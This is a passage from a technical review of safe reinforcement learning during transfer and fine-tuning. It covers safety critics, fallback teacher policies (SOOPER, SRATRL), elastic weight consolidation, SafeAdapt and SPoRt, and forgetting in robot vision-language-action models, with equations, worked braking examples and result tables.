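where $I(s)$ is 1 if the system has failed (the robot has fallen over, say) and 0 otherwise. On the new task, the controller proposes several actions, and the system discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold $\varepsilon$. It picks one of the remaining actions, or the least risky one if none passes. Training also penalises risky proposals, so the controller gradually makes fewer of them.

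Training the safety critic on data from a random controller makes even careful actions look dangerous, because the controller may still fail a moment after taking one. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on behaviour it has already filtered. During this phase, they also prefer actions just below the risk threshold, so that the critic learns where the boundary lies.

The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ makes distant failures look less likely. At 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps has an estimated risk of 0.12, which would be accepted under a threshold of 0.2. The estimate rises as the failure approaches, but by then it may be too late to avoid the failure.

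Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout training, under four assumptions:

- The safety critic's estimates are exact.
- Its training data cover the states and actions that occur on the new task.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
- An action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

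They state that they don't make these assumptions in their experiments. The first two are especially doubtful when the dynamics change. For example, a safety critic trained on the dry road would let the car delay braking until it was 30 m from the obstacle. On the wet road, the critic would start rejecting actions only after the crash had become unavoidable. The published fine-tuning procedure doesn't update the critic on the new task, so crashes there would not correct it.

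The experiments, all in simulation, mostly involved milder changes. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava only 1% of the time during learning. With the threshold at $\varepsilon=0.05$, the agent took a long detour around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s. Plain fine-tuning led to about three times as many falls. Learning was also faster and steadier with the filter, because falls cut fewer episodes short.

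In the third task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube by a larger angle than in the source task. The hand dropped the cube least often with the filter but rotated it better with plain fine-tuning, because the filter was too restrictive for the harder task.

### A guide trained on safety cost alone

A veto helps little if the controller has no good alternative. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* therefore transfers a complete controller, called the guide, which can take over. The guide trains in a controlled environment with a safety cost but no task reward, so the same guide can serve several tasks. A bonus for distance moved keeps it from standing still. Without the bonus, the guide was still safe, but it explored a smaller area and the new controller learned more slowly.

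On the target task, the new controller (the student) starts every episode. After the first unsafe event, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also receives a bonus for actions that the guide would likely choose, and the weight of this bonus rises when the student's safety cost is too high. The guide limits further violations but can't prevent the first one. This can be enough to keep the average safety cost per episode within a limit, but it can't enforce a rule that forbids all violations.

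The accompanying theorem shows that a guide that is safe on the source task is also safe on the target task under two conditions. The target's cost limit must be at least as high as the source's, and the guide's expected future cost must be the same in corresponding states of the two tasks. The second condition assumes most of the conclusion. It can hold when the goal position changes, but not when the road becomes wet.

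The researchers compared the method with several others on three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a simulator for safe reinforcement learning, and ran each experiment ten times. Only their method and EGPO stayed within the safety limit throughout training, and EGPO had the advantage of an expert trained on the target task. Algorithms that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early on. Starting from pretrained weights didn't make training safer and sometimes made learning worse.

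The results also depended on how the student and the guide shared data collection. The student exceeded the limit early in training when it collected all the data. Training was safe when the guide collected all of it, but the student didn't become both safe and good at the task. Gradually reducing the guide's share on a fixed schedule did not reliably keep training safe.

### SOOPER: handing over before the limit is reached

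The guide takes over after something has gone wrong. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead predict when a handover will be necessary. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a conservative controller from a simulator or from recorded data, which they call the prior policy. At each step $t$, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come:

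$$\Phi_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{k}c_k+\gamma^{t}\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

The forecast $\hat Q_c$ is for the case where the new controller takes its proposed action $a_t$ and the prior policy takes all later actions. If $\Phi_t$ is below the cost limit $d$, the new controller takes $a_t$. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Suppose the limit is 10, a race car has accumulated a cost of 3, and we ignore the discount. If the new controller's action would take the car close to an obstacle and the forecast is 5, the total is 8 and the car proceeds. If the action would take the car even closer and the forecast is 8, the total is 11, so the prior policy steers instead.

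The forecast comes from several neural networks that have learned to predict the car's next state. Wherever their predictions differ, SOOPER adds a penalty to the expected cost, much as SPiDR does when simulators disagree. In SOOPER, however, the networks continue to learn from real data, so the penalty shrinks and the new controller can do more of the driving. Each round of training has three steps:

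1. Run an episode on the real system, with the prior policy ready to take over.
2. Retrain the prediction networks on all the data collected so far.
3. Update the cost forecast and train the new controller inside the learned model, with a bonus for visiting states where the predictions are uncertain.

The new controller is allowed to behave dangerously inside the model because nothing real can break. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the controller receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point. If that estimate is 20 and a safe route is worth 35, training favours the safe route. In tests without this rule, the controller got no signal that it had triggered a handover, and its costs stayed high.

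### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Their main assumptions are:

- Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The dynamics, the reward and the cost change smoothly, at rates with known bounds.
- The real dynamics lie within the error bars of the learned model.
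- The prior policy meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start.
- From any state, the prior policy's future cost is no higher than that of the best safe controller.

The last assumption is demanding, because the new controller may hand over control in a situation that the prior policy never encountered in training. A second theorem shows that the average shortfall in reward during learning shrinks towards zero if the system can learn the dynamics quickly enough.

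The safety proof also needs a large penalty for uncertain predictions. The factor that multiplies the uncertainty is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the model's error bars, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the disturbances and $\bar C$ is a constant that is at least as large as the highest cost per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $n=6$, $\beta=2$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\bar C=1$, the factor is about 6,800. An uncertainty of only 0.01 then adds 68 to the forecast in a single step, and with a limit of 10, the prior policy would do all the driving. In their ablation experiments, Wendl and colleagues vary $\lambda$ as a setting. Higher values made it more certain that the controller met the limit, and lower values earned more reward.

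### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained a prior policy under altered dynamics and continued training under the true ones. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the safety limit on every task. On each task, it performed at least as well as the other methods that met the limit. It remained safe when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although such noise violates the theorem's assumptions.

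The old controller also made learning faster. In one navigation task, the researchers reduced the size of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. SOOPER learned the new task with the old controller as both starting point and fallback. A version that started from the same weights but used a hand-written braking routine as its fallback was safe but learned more slowly. When the new controller started from random weights, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with the old controller as a fallback.

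In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. A second test used a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit.

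This is direct evidence of safety during training on a real machine, though only for one car and one course. The limit applies only to average cost, and SOOPER needs a reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list both guarantees about particular unsafe states and learning without resets as open problems.

### A teacher for lane changes

Huang and colleagues extended the guide idea to lane changes on a simulated highway with a method called Safety-Regulated Adaptive Transfer Reinforcement Learning (SRATRL). The teacher learns on a simpler highway, where it earns a reward only for moving. On the target task, the student has to reach the rightmost lane while keeping up its speed and avoiding collisions. The safety cost is positive whenever the gap to a nearby vehicle is shorter than 1.2 s.

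The student drives until the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and the teacher then drives until the episode ends. At 22 m/s, the cost becomes positive when the gap falls below 26.4 m. A threshold of 0.1 triggers a takeover at 23.8 m and a threshold of 0.5 at 13.2 m. After every 4,000 steps, the algorithm adjusts the threshold:

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+0.5\,(r^{*}-\hat r)$$

within fixed bounds, where $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps driven by the teacher and $r^{*}$ is a reference value. Of the four reference values tested, 0.05 gave the highest reward. If the teacher has recently driven 25% of the time, the threshold falls by 0.1 and the teacher takes over sooner. If the teacher has driven less than 5% of the time, the threshold rises. A higher threshold in itself leads to fewer takeovers, which raises the threshold further. A falling share of teacher driving is therefore weak evidence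 that the student has become safer.

SRATRL also changes the target value that the critic learns from:

$$y=r+\beta\,\log\pi_T(a\,|\,s)+\gamma\,V(s')$$

Here $\pi_T(a\,|\,s)$ is the probability that the teacher would choose the student's action, and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. The multiplier $\beta$ grows while the student's safety cost is too high. The added term is $-0.69\beta$ for an action the teacher would choose half the time and $-4.6\beta$ for one it would choose 1% of the time. An unsafe student is therefore pushed strongly to imitate the teacher, and less strongly as it becomes safer. The term penalises any action the teacher would rarely choose, dangerous or not, so it can discourage a safe manoeuvre that the teacher never learned.

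Finally, the algorithm weights each step driven by the teacher by the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_S(a\,|\,s)}{\pi_T(a\,|\,s)}$$

which it keeps within fixed bounds. $\pi_S$ is the student's probability of choosing the same action, and the student's own steps have a weight of 1. Suppose the teacher brakes with probability 0.8 in a situation where the student would brake with probability 0.1. The weight is 0.125, unless the lower bound is higher. This keeps learning stable when the two controllers behave very differently, but it also plays down the rescues that differ most from the student's habits. In the experiments, the weighting helped. Without it, the crash ratio (the share of episodes with a collision) rose from 0.01 to 0.05 in medium traffic.

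### Results in light, medium and dense traffic

Huang and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps and then tested it in 100 episodes per random seed. They compared SRATRL with EGPO, plain fine-tuning of the old controller, and two constrained algorithms that learned from scratch, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag. The table gives the average safety cost per episode and the crash ratio after training.

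| Method | Cost, low density | Cost, medium | Cost, high | Crash ratio, low density | Crash ratio, medium | Crash ratio, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| EGPO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| SAC-Lag | 1.92 | 1.69 | 1.84 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

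SRATRL had the lowest cost at every density and was also the fastest, at 21.8 m/s in medium traffic compared with 20.3 m/s for PPO-Lag. These figures describe safety on the target task. The evidence on safety during training comes from the training curves, where SRATRL had the lowest cost for most of the run and a low crash ratio.

Fine-tuning was safer than PPO-Lag by crash rate but not by cost. In medium traffic, the fine-tuned controller crashed in 3% of episodes, against 5% for PPO-Lag, but it kept shorter gaps and its cost was 0.84, against 0.68. The same pattern held at the other two traffic densities. Fine-tuning beat SAC-Lag on both measures.

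The difference in crashes is also less certain than the difference between SRATRL and PPO-Lag. With five seeds, for example, crash ratios of 0.03 and 0.05 would mean 15 and 25 crashes in 500 episodes. That difference could be due to chance, while a difference between 5 and 25 crashes very probably would not be.

Fine-tuning looks worse when we compare it with leaving the old controller unchanged. In medium traffic, the old controller crashed in 1% of episodes and had a cost of 0.25. Fine-tuning raised its speed from 18.8 to 20.5 m/s and its reward from 30.4 to 44.6, but tripled the crash rate and more than tripled the cost.

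Huang and colleagues also tested the controllers among cars that followed recorded trajectories from a real American highway, US-101. All of them did worse:

| Method | Cost | Crash ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| EGPO | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| PPO-Lag | 1.08 | 0.15 |
| SAC-Lag | 2.31 | 0.39 |

In recorded traffic, SRATRL crashed nine times as often as in medium simulated traffic, and its advantage over fine-tuning shrank to one percentage point. Some of these crashes may be artificial, since a recorded car can't brake when the controlled car cuts in front of it. But a crash in one episode out of eleven is still far too many for a real road. The low crash ratios in the first table therefore depend on the simulated traffic.

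### The teacher must be safe where it takes over

The lane-changing teacher was already safe on the target task, so the study can't show how SRATRL would perform with an unsafe one. The paper's theorem doesn't show this either. It bounds how far the total reward of the student and teacher together can differ from the teacher's own, and Huang and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee safety. The bound is also very loose. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the student gives every action a probability of at least 1%, the bound exceeds the highest possible return unless the teacher is driving for about 99.7% of the two controllers' total disagreement.

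An engineer should therefore test the teacher on the target task before relying on it, and start some of those tests in the situations where it will have to take over. For example, a teacher that always keeps a long gap may never have learned what to do when the gap is short.

Even a perfect teacher can take over too late. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, a minimum gap of 1.2 s corresponds to 24 m, so the safety cost stays zero until the car is closer than that. But the car needs 25 m to stop on the dry road. If the teacher takes over at 23 m and brakes fully at once, the car still hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s on the dry road and 14.7 m/s on the wet road. The same gap is often enough in flowing traffic because the vehicle ahead is moving too. SOOPER's forecast could trigger an earlier handover, but only if its model has learned how the car brakes on that road.

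### Safe training can still produce an unsafe controller

When a teacher can intervene during training, the recorded crash rate measures the student and teacher together. Suppose the student alone would crash in 6% of episodes and the teacher prevents five out of every six of those crashes. The training log shows crashes in 1% of episodes, but the rate rises to 6% after the teacher is removed.

In the Safety Gym experiments, EGPO stayed within the cost limit throughout training, but the controller it produced was not safe without the expert. In the lane-changing study, Huang and colleagues tested a version with fixed teacher intervention and none of their three additions. Its final student crashed in 34–39% of test episodes, although the teacher alone crashed in only 1% in medium traffic. Adding the sample weighting reduced the range to 13–24%, and then adding the changed value target reduced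 it to 6–9%. Only the full method, which also adjusts the takeover threshold, reached 1–2%.

To measure target-task safety, the engineer has to switch the teacher off and test the student alone. SOOPER's new controller also has to be tested alone, because the guarantee covers it only while it runs with the prior policy. If the prior policy stays on board as a permanent safety filter, the engineer has to check that it still works in every situation where the finished controller may need it.

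## Keeping old safety behaviour when the weights are updated

A controller that is safe on the new task without its teacher may have become unsafe on the old one. This matters if the vehicle will return to the old task, for example when a drone drops its payload or a dry road gets wet again. Keeping a copy of the old weights, or putting all changes in a removable module, avoids the problem. Otherwise, fine-tuning overwrites the old weights, so training has to restrict how they change in order to preserve the old safety behaviour.

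### How learning a new task erases safe actions

Suppose a car starts braking $w_1+w_2x$ metres from an obstacle, where $x$ is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. With $w_1=30$ and $w_2=22$, it brakes at 30 m in the dry, where it needs 25 m to stop, and at 52 m in the wet, where it needs 50 m. An engineer then fine-tunes the controller on dry roads only, with a reward for braking late. Because $x$ is always 0, $w_2$ doesn't change, but $w_1$ falls to 27. The car is still safe in the dry, but in the wet it now brakes at 49 m and hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s.

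The car became unsafe on wet roads, which the new reward did not involve, because its behaviour there shares the weight $w_1$ with the newly trained situation. The new data also contained no wet-road crash that could have corrected the change. In a real network, thousands of weights each affect behaviour in many situations, so the side effects of an update are much harder to foresee.

The simplest remedy is to keep training on the old task alongside the new one. This requires the old simulator or recordings, and it can slow down the new learning. When Coursey and colleagues mixed old experience into training on their damaged HalfCheetah, the controller forgot less than with any other method tested, but its final reward was 505, compared with 2,079 for ordinary training. On their two other benchmarks, the method ran out of memory.

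### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs old data only once, to estimate how much each weight mattered on the old task. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the present value of weight $i$, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ comes from $N$ states and actions recorded on the old task:

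$$F_i\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a_n\,|\,s_n)\Big)^2$$

$F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would noticeably change the probabilities of the old actions. Training can change unimportant weights freely, but important ones are pulled back toward their old values, as if by a spring.

A strong enough reward can still move the weights too far from their old values. In the braking example, suppose that $\lambda F_1=1$ and that each metre of later braking lowers the new loss by 1.5. The total loss, including the penalty, is then lowest when $w_1$ has moved by 1.5 m. The car brakes at 50.5 m in the wet and just stops in time. If the engineer doubles the reward, $w_1$ moves by 3 m and the car crashes. Anisimov and colleagues likewise object that the penalty only encourages the weights to stay close, so it can't guarantee anything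 about safety.

The importance estimate can also underrate weights that matter for safety. $F_i$ is an average over recorded states, so a weight that affects only one state in 10,000 counts for very little, even if that state is an emergency. Coursey and colleagues used only the last episode of each task as their sample, and a single good episode may contain no emergency.

Very confident actions cause a further problem. If a controller chooses between two actions and brakes with probability $p$, the average squared derivative of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the braking score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p=0.999$. A tiny change in the score makes little difference to a confident controller, but this low importance value also permits large changes, which can reverse the decision.

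### Three robots and an unchanged safety rule

Coursey and colleagues compared EWC with safe reinforcement learning on three simulated benchmarks, with five random seeds per method. In each benchmark, the safety rule stayed the same while the body or the task changed. The damaged HalfCheetah had to run without exceeding 3.2 m/s. A four-legged robot called Ant had a similar speed limit and lost either its front legs or its back legs. The robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping the coffee mug in its way.

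They also built Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and adds the EWC penalty. The table compares it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and with PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety term. The costs are averages per task, and the arm's cost depends on how far the mug tilts.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
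|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

EWC alone did not make the robots safe, because it preserves both safe and unsafe behaviour, and PPO had learned to break the speed limit from the start. Coursey and colleagues therefore tried giving less importance to weights associated with actions that had a high safety cost, to make those actions easier to unlearn. This did not reliably reduce violations either, and the safety cost on Ant was 11,209.

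On the two running robots, Safe EWC had the lowest cost of all the methods tested, and its reward was close to CPO's. But on the arm it completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so part of its lower cost probably comes from doing too little, as with CPPO-PID.

The arm's costs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 92,000 for CPO, which is more than its average cost, and about 23,000 for Safe EWC. These figures combine differences between seeds with differences between the three tasks, so they don't show how much of the gap between the two methods is due to chance. They are not enough to conclude that Safe EWC makes an arm 2.75 times safer.

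The timing of the violations is more informative. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first switched from the tap task to the button task, although the rule about the mug had not changed, and jumped again when the arm returned to the button task. With the running robots, violations also rose at the start of a new stage for every method that Coursey and colleagues plotted.

They take the jumps as a sign that CPO forgets its safety constraint. The first jump may not show forgetting, because the arm had never needed to avoid the mug on its way to the button. The second is better evidence, since the arm had already practised that task. Safe EWC showed no such jumps, but its arm rarely completed its tasks and so had fewer chances to tip the mug.

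None of the benchmark scores measures forgotten safety directly. The forgetting score measures how much reward or task success a controller has lost when it returns to a task. On the arm, it was 0.56 for CPO and 0.07 for Safe EWC, but a controller can also score low because it learned little in the first place. An engineer repeating the experiment could measure forgotten safety by recording the safety cost on the old task just before the change and again on return.

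The researchers also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the HalfCheetah, the cost rose from 393 to 6,423, and they suggest that the added term was too weak. But this version's reward, forgetting and cost match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the term probably had no effect. This would happen if the recorded cost entered the loss as a constant, because a constant has no gradient and can't change the weights, however large it is.

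### SafeAdapt: a box of safe weights

Anisimov and colleagues' method, SafeAdapt, replaces the spring with a fixed boundary. Before fine-tuning starts, it finds a region around the old weights in which every network is safe on the old task. It works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. In Frozen Lake, moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe.
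2. The algorithm lists every safety-critical state, meaning every state with at least one unsafe action, and records which actions are safe there.
3. It checks that the old controller puts enough probability on the safe actions in all of these states. If the controller fails this check, the method stops.
4. It looks for the largest box around the old weights in which every possible network passes the same check. Each weight $\theta_i$ has its own permitted range, from $\theta_i^{\text{old}}-\alpha_i$ to $\theta_i^{\text{old}}+\alpha_i$.
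5. Fine-tuning on the new task proceeds as usual, but after every update, the algorithm clips any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

A box contains infinitely many networks, so the algorithm uses intervals to check them all at once. If a unit multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, its output must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. The algorithm passes such intervals through all the layers to obtain a worst case for the action probabilities. The intervals get looser with every layer, because the calculation allows for combinations of extreme values that no single network could produce. A deep network may therefore end up with a much smaller box than necessary, which limits how far its weights can change during learning.

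### The threshold for a safe choice

The finished controller always takes its most probable action, so the check in steps 3 and 4 has to ensure that this action is safe. Suppose a state has $k$ safe actions with a total probability of $P$, and

$$P>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

The most probable safe action has at least the average probability of the safe actions, $P/k$, which is more than $1/(1+k)$. The unsafe actions together have probability $1-P$, which is less than $1/(1+k)$, so each is less probable than that safe action, and the most probable action overall must be safe. The threshold for $P$ is 1/2 with one safe action and 3/4 with three.

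A controller that misses the threshold may still be safe. Suppose the two safe actions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and an unsafe one has 0.4. The safe total is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 2/3, but the controller still takes the safe action with probability 0.5. With 0.38 and 0.23 on the safe actions and 0.39 on the unsafe one, the safe total is slightly higher, at 0.61, and the controller takes the unsafe action. (One part of the paper's first proposition treats a missed threshold as proof of an unsafe choice. Its appendix contains counterexamples like these, so an engineer should treat a missed threshold as inconclusive.)

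SafeAdapt can reduce the number of inconclusive cases by sharpening the probabilities, without changing their order, before the check. If we raise 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to the tenth power and rescale them to add up to 1, the safe actions total about 0.90, and the controller passes.

### What SafeAdapt preserved

In the 4×4 version of Frozen Lake, all three ways of fine-tuning learned the new task perfectly. They differed greatly in what remained of the old one, averaged over ten runs:

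| Method | Safe choices in critical states, old task | Safe trajectories, old task | Goal reached, old task | Goal reached, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After plain fine-tuning, the controller still chose a safe action in 88% of the critical states, but a single unsafe action on the usual route is enough to send the agent into a hole. The input included a number identifying the task, so the network could have treated the two tasks differently, but nothing in plain fine-tuning trained it to keep the old behaviour.

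A test of ordinary trajectories can also miss unsafe behaviour. In a second grid world, Poisoned Apple, all the old-task trajectories stayed safe after plain fine-tuning and after EWC, but the controllers from both methods chose safely in only 93% of the critical states on average. The agent didn't pass through the states where it had become unsafe, though a different starting point could expose the fault.

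SafeAdapt's restriction made it slightly less successful at the new task on larger grids. On an 8×8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept every old-task trajectory safe but reached the new goal in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other two methods. The researchers used the same network size and training settings for every grid, so a larger network might do better.

SafeAdapt's theorem guarantees that every version of the controller during fine-tuning would act safely if it were put back on the old task and always took its most probable action. The theorem doesn't cover the new holes, and the box may not contain any network that can do the new task. It contains none if the new task requires an action that is unsafe on the old one and the network can't tell the two tasks apart.

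The method also needs a finite list of states. A grid has a few dozen, but a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates make up 12 continuous variables. Dividing each one into only ten levels gives a trillion combinations, and the certificate would still not cover the values in between. Camera images would produce far more combinations.

Labelling actions is also harder for a moving vehicle. SafeAdapt's rule covers only the next step, and the theorem assumes that every critical state has a safe action. On the wet road, where the car needs 50 m to stop, no action is safe 40 m from the obstacle. The engineer would have to label every earlier action that leads to such a point as unsafe, which requires knowing how the car brakes. But the certificate applies to the network itself, whereas Anisimov and colleagues argue that a runtime filter may hide forgetting without preventing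 it.

### Limiting the ratio of action probabilities

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, restrict the controller's behaviour instead of its weights. Their method works with continuous states and needs no list of unsafe actions. In every state $s$, no action $a$ may become more than $\alpha$ times as likely as it was under the old controller:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\,|\,s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\,|\,s)}\le\alpha$$

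If the old controller violates the safety requirement with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in an episode of $T$ steps, and the dynamics and starting states are unchanged, then the new controller's violation probability is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\alpha^{T}$$

To see why, consider one particular unsafe trajectory. Its probability is

$$\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,a_t)$$

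where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $p$ describes the dynamics. Replacing the old controller with the new one changes only the $T$ factors that contain $\pi$, and each of them grows by a factor of $\alpha$ at most. The trajectory can therefore become at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely. The same is true of every other unsafe trajectory, so it is also true of their total probability.

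The bound grows very quickly with the length of the episode. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\alpha=1.05$, it is

$$0.001\times1.05^{100}\approx0.13$$

after 100 steps. It exceeds 1 after 142 steps, or about 7 seconds at 20 decisions a second, and a limit of 17 after 200 steps is useless for a probability. To keep the violation probability below 1% over 200 steps, the engineer would have to reduce $\alpha$ to about 1.0115.

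Such small ratios leave little room for learning. Cloete and colleagues use controllers that draw each action from a bell-shaped distribution. When $\alpha=1.05$, their formula allows the average of a single steering command to move by at most about 5% of the old standard deviation. If the old controller's steering had a standard deviation of 2°, fine-tuning could shift its average by only about 0.1° in any state. A controller with no randomness couldn't change at all, because any new action would have had zero probability under the old controller.

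The bound on source-task safety requires the dynamics to stay the same, but the controller can still be fine-tuned on a different system. The old dynamics apply again when the updated controller returns to the old task, so the bound holds there provided that the ratio limit holds in every state. A more general version of the theorem covers changed dynamics, but it also requires a limit on how much more likely each next state may become. A wet road can lead to states that were practically impossible on a dry one, in which case no useful limit exists.

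### How loose the bound is in practice

The engineer also has to estimate $\varepsilon$ by running the old controller. If $N$ independent episodes contain no violation, the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. It takes about 4,600 episodes without a violation to show with 99% confidence that this probability is at most 0.001. Running that many episodes is easy in a simulator but very slow on a real robot.

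Cloete and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They made each decision last longer and cut the maximum episode from 100 steps to 21, because the bound would otherwise have been useless. About 10,000 episodes gave $\varepsilon=0.009$ for the old controller. They then trained a new controller to reach the goal faster. At every step, a small optimisation replaced the new controller's proposed action distribution with the closest one that respected the ratio limit. The optimisation takes milliseconds, but the robot must keep the old network on board.

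With $\alpha=1.12$, the theorem's upper bound on the violation rate was 0.1, and the robot reached the goal in an average of 13.7 steps instead of 14.0. Engineers would rarely accept a possible 10% violation rate to save 2% of the steps. At about $\alpha=1.25$, the bound reached 1. Over the same range, upper limits calculated from 1,000 test episodes stayed at around 0.025, so the controller was much safer than the theorem could show.

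The limit on the ratio seems to help even when the bound is useless. At $\alpha=100$, the trained controller reached the goal in about 14% fewer steps than the old one, and the upper limit from the tests was still about 0.025. Another controller, trained with no regard for the hazard and restricted only afterwards, had many more violations at that ratio, and its average path crossed the hazard. Applying the restriction during training therefore matters, because the controller can still learn to work within it.

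### Forgetting in pretrained robot models

For large pretrained robot models, the evidence of forgetting mostly concerns skills. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on a two-armed robot. The original model moved towards the correct object in most trials but never grasped it. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of picking up coloured cubes, a little over two minutes of data, it picked up the cubes in 65% of trials. However, it no longer tried to carry objects to a container, which it had attempted in 25% of trials before fine-tuning.

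With 20 trials in each condition, that drop is from five attempts to none, which is only moderately strong evidence. The simulated results are much clearer. A version of the model that succeeded in 90.8% of trials across ten tasks fell to 16.6% after fine-tuning on two block-stacking tasks, and it failed completely at six of the ten. When it was fine-tuned through small LoRA modules instead, it succeeded in 28.0% of trials while the modules were active.

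Garg and colleagues' remedy is rehearsal that doesn't need the original training data, which companies often keep private. They run the frozen old model on the target robot with familiar instructions, record what it does, and mix the recordings with the new demonstrations in equal parts. In simulation, ten recordings per old task raised the success rate on those tasks from 16.6% to 70.6%, and performance on the new tasks also improved slightly. On the real robot, the trained model picked up and placed objects in 55% of trials, although none of the recorded attempts had grasped anything.

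Rehearsal worked less well when the researchers also changed the camera position. In that case, the old model's success rate fell from 51.6% before fine-tuning to 21.4% after plain fine-tuning and 36.0% after fine-tuning with rehearsal. Rehearsal can also preserve unsafe behaviour. On the real robot, the researchers discarded recordings with unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the rim of a basket, because the model would otherwise have learned to repeat it.

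The training method also affects forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which for a robot means imitation. The researchers trained OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Both methods improved its performance on the can, but imitation made it worse at the drawers, while reinforcement learning hardly changed its performance on them. Three experiments with language models gave the same result, but the robot evidence comes from this one simulated task.

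Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on actions the model already takes and makes the successful ones more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to the old behaviour. Training on demonstrations can move the model to a distant solution, even if a closer one would work as well. They measured distance with the same $D_{\text{KL}}$ that distillation minimises, averaged over states from the new task.

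In a small image-classification experiment, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the importance-weighted change in the weights, which EWC penalises. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training to copy the solution closest to the old behaviour, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the old behaviour, and well-chosen demonstrations can do the same.

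Reinforcement learning does not protect old safety behaviour if the new task has no solution close to the old behaviour. Plain fine-tuning in Frozen Lake also used reinforcement learning, but the old controller never reached the new goal, so it had to change considerably and lost its old safety. The average distance between the old and new controllers can also stay small while behaviour changes completely in a few rare states, which may be the ones where the old controller braked.

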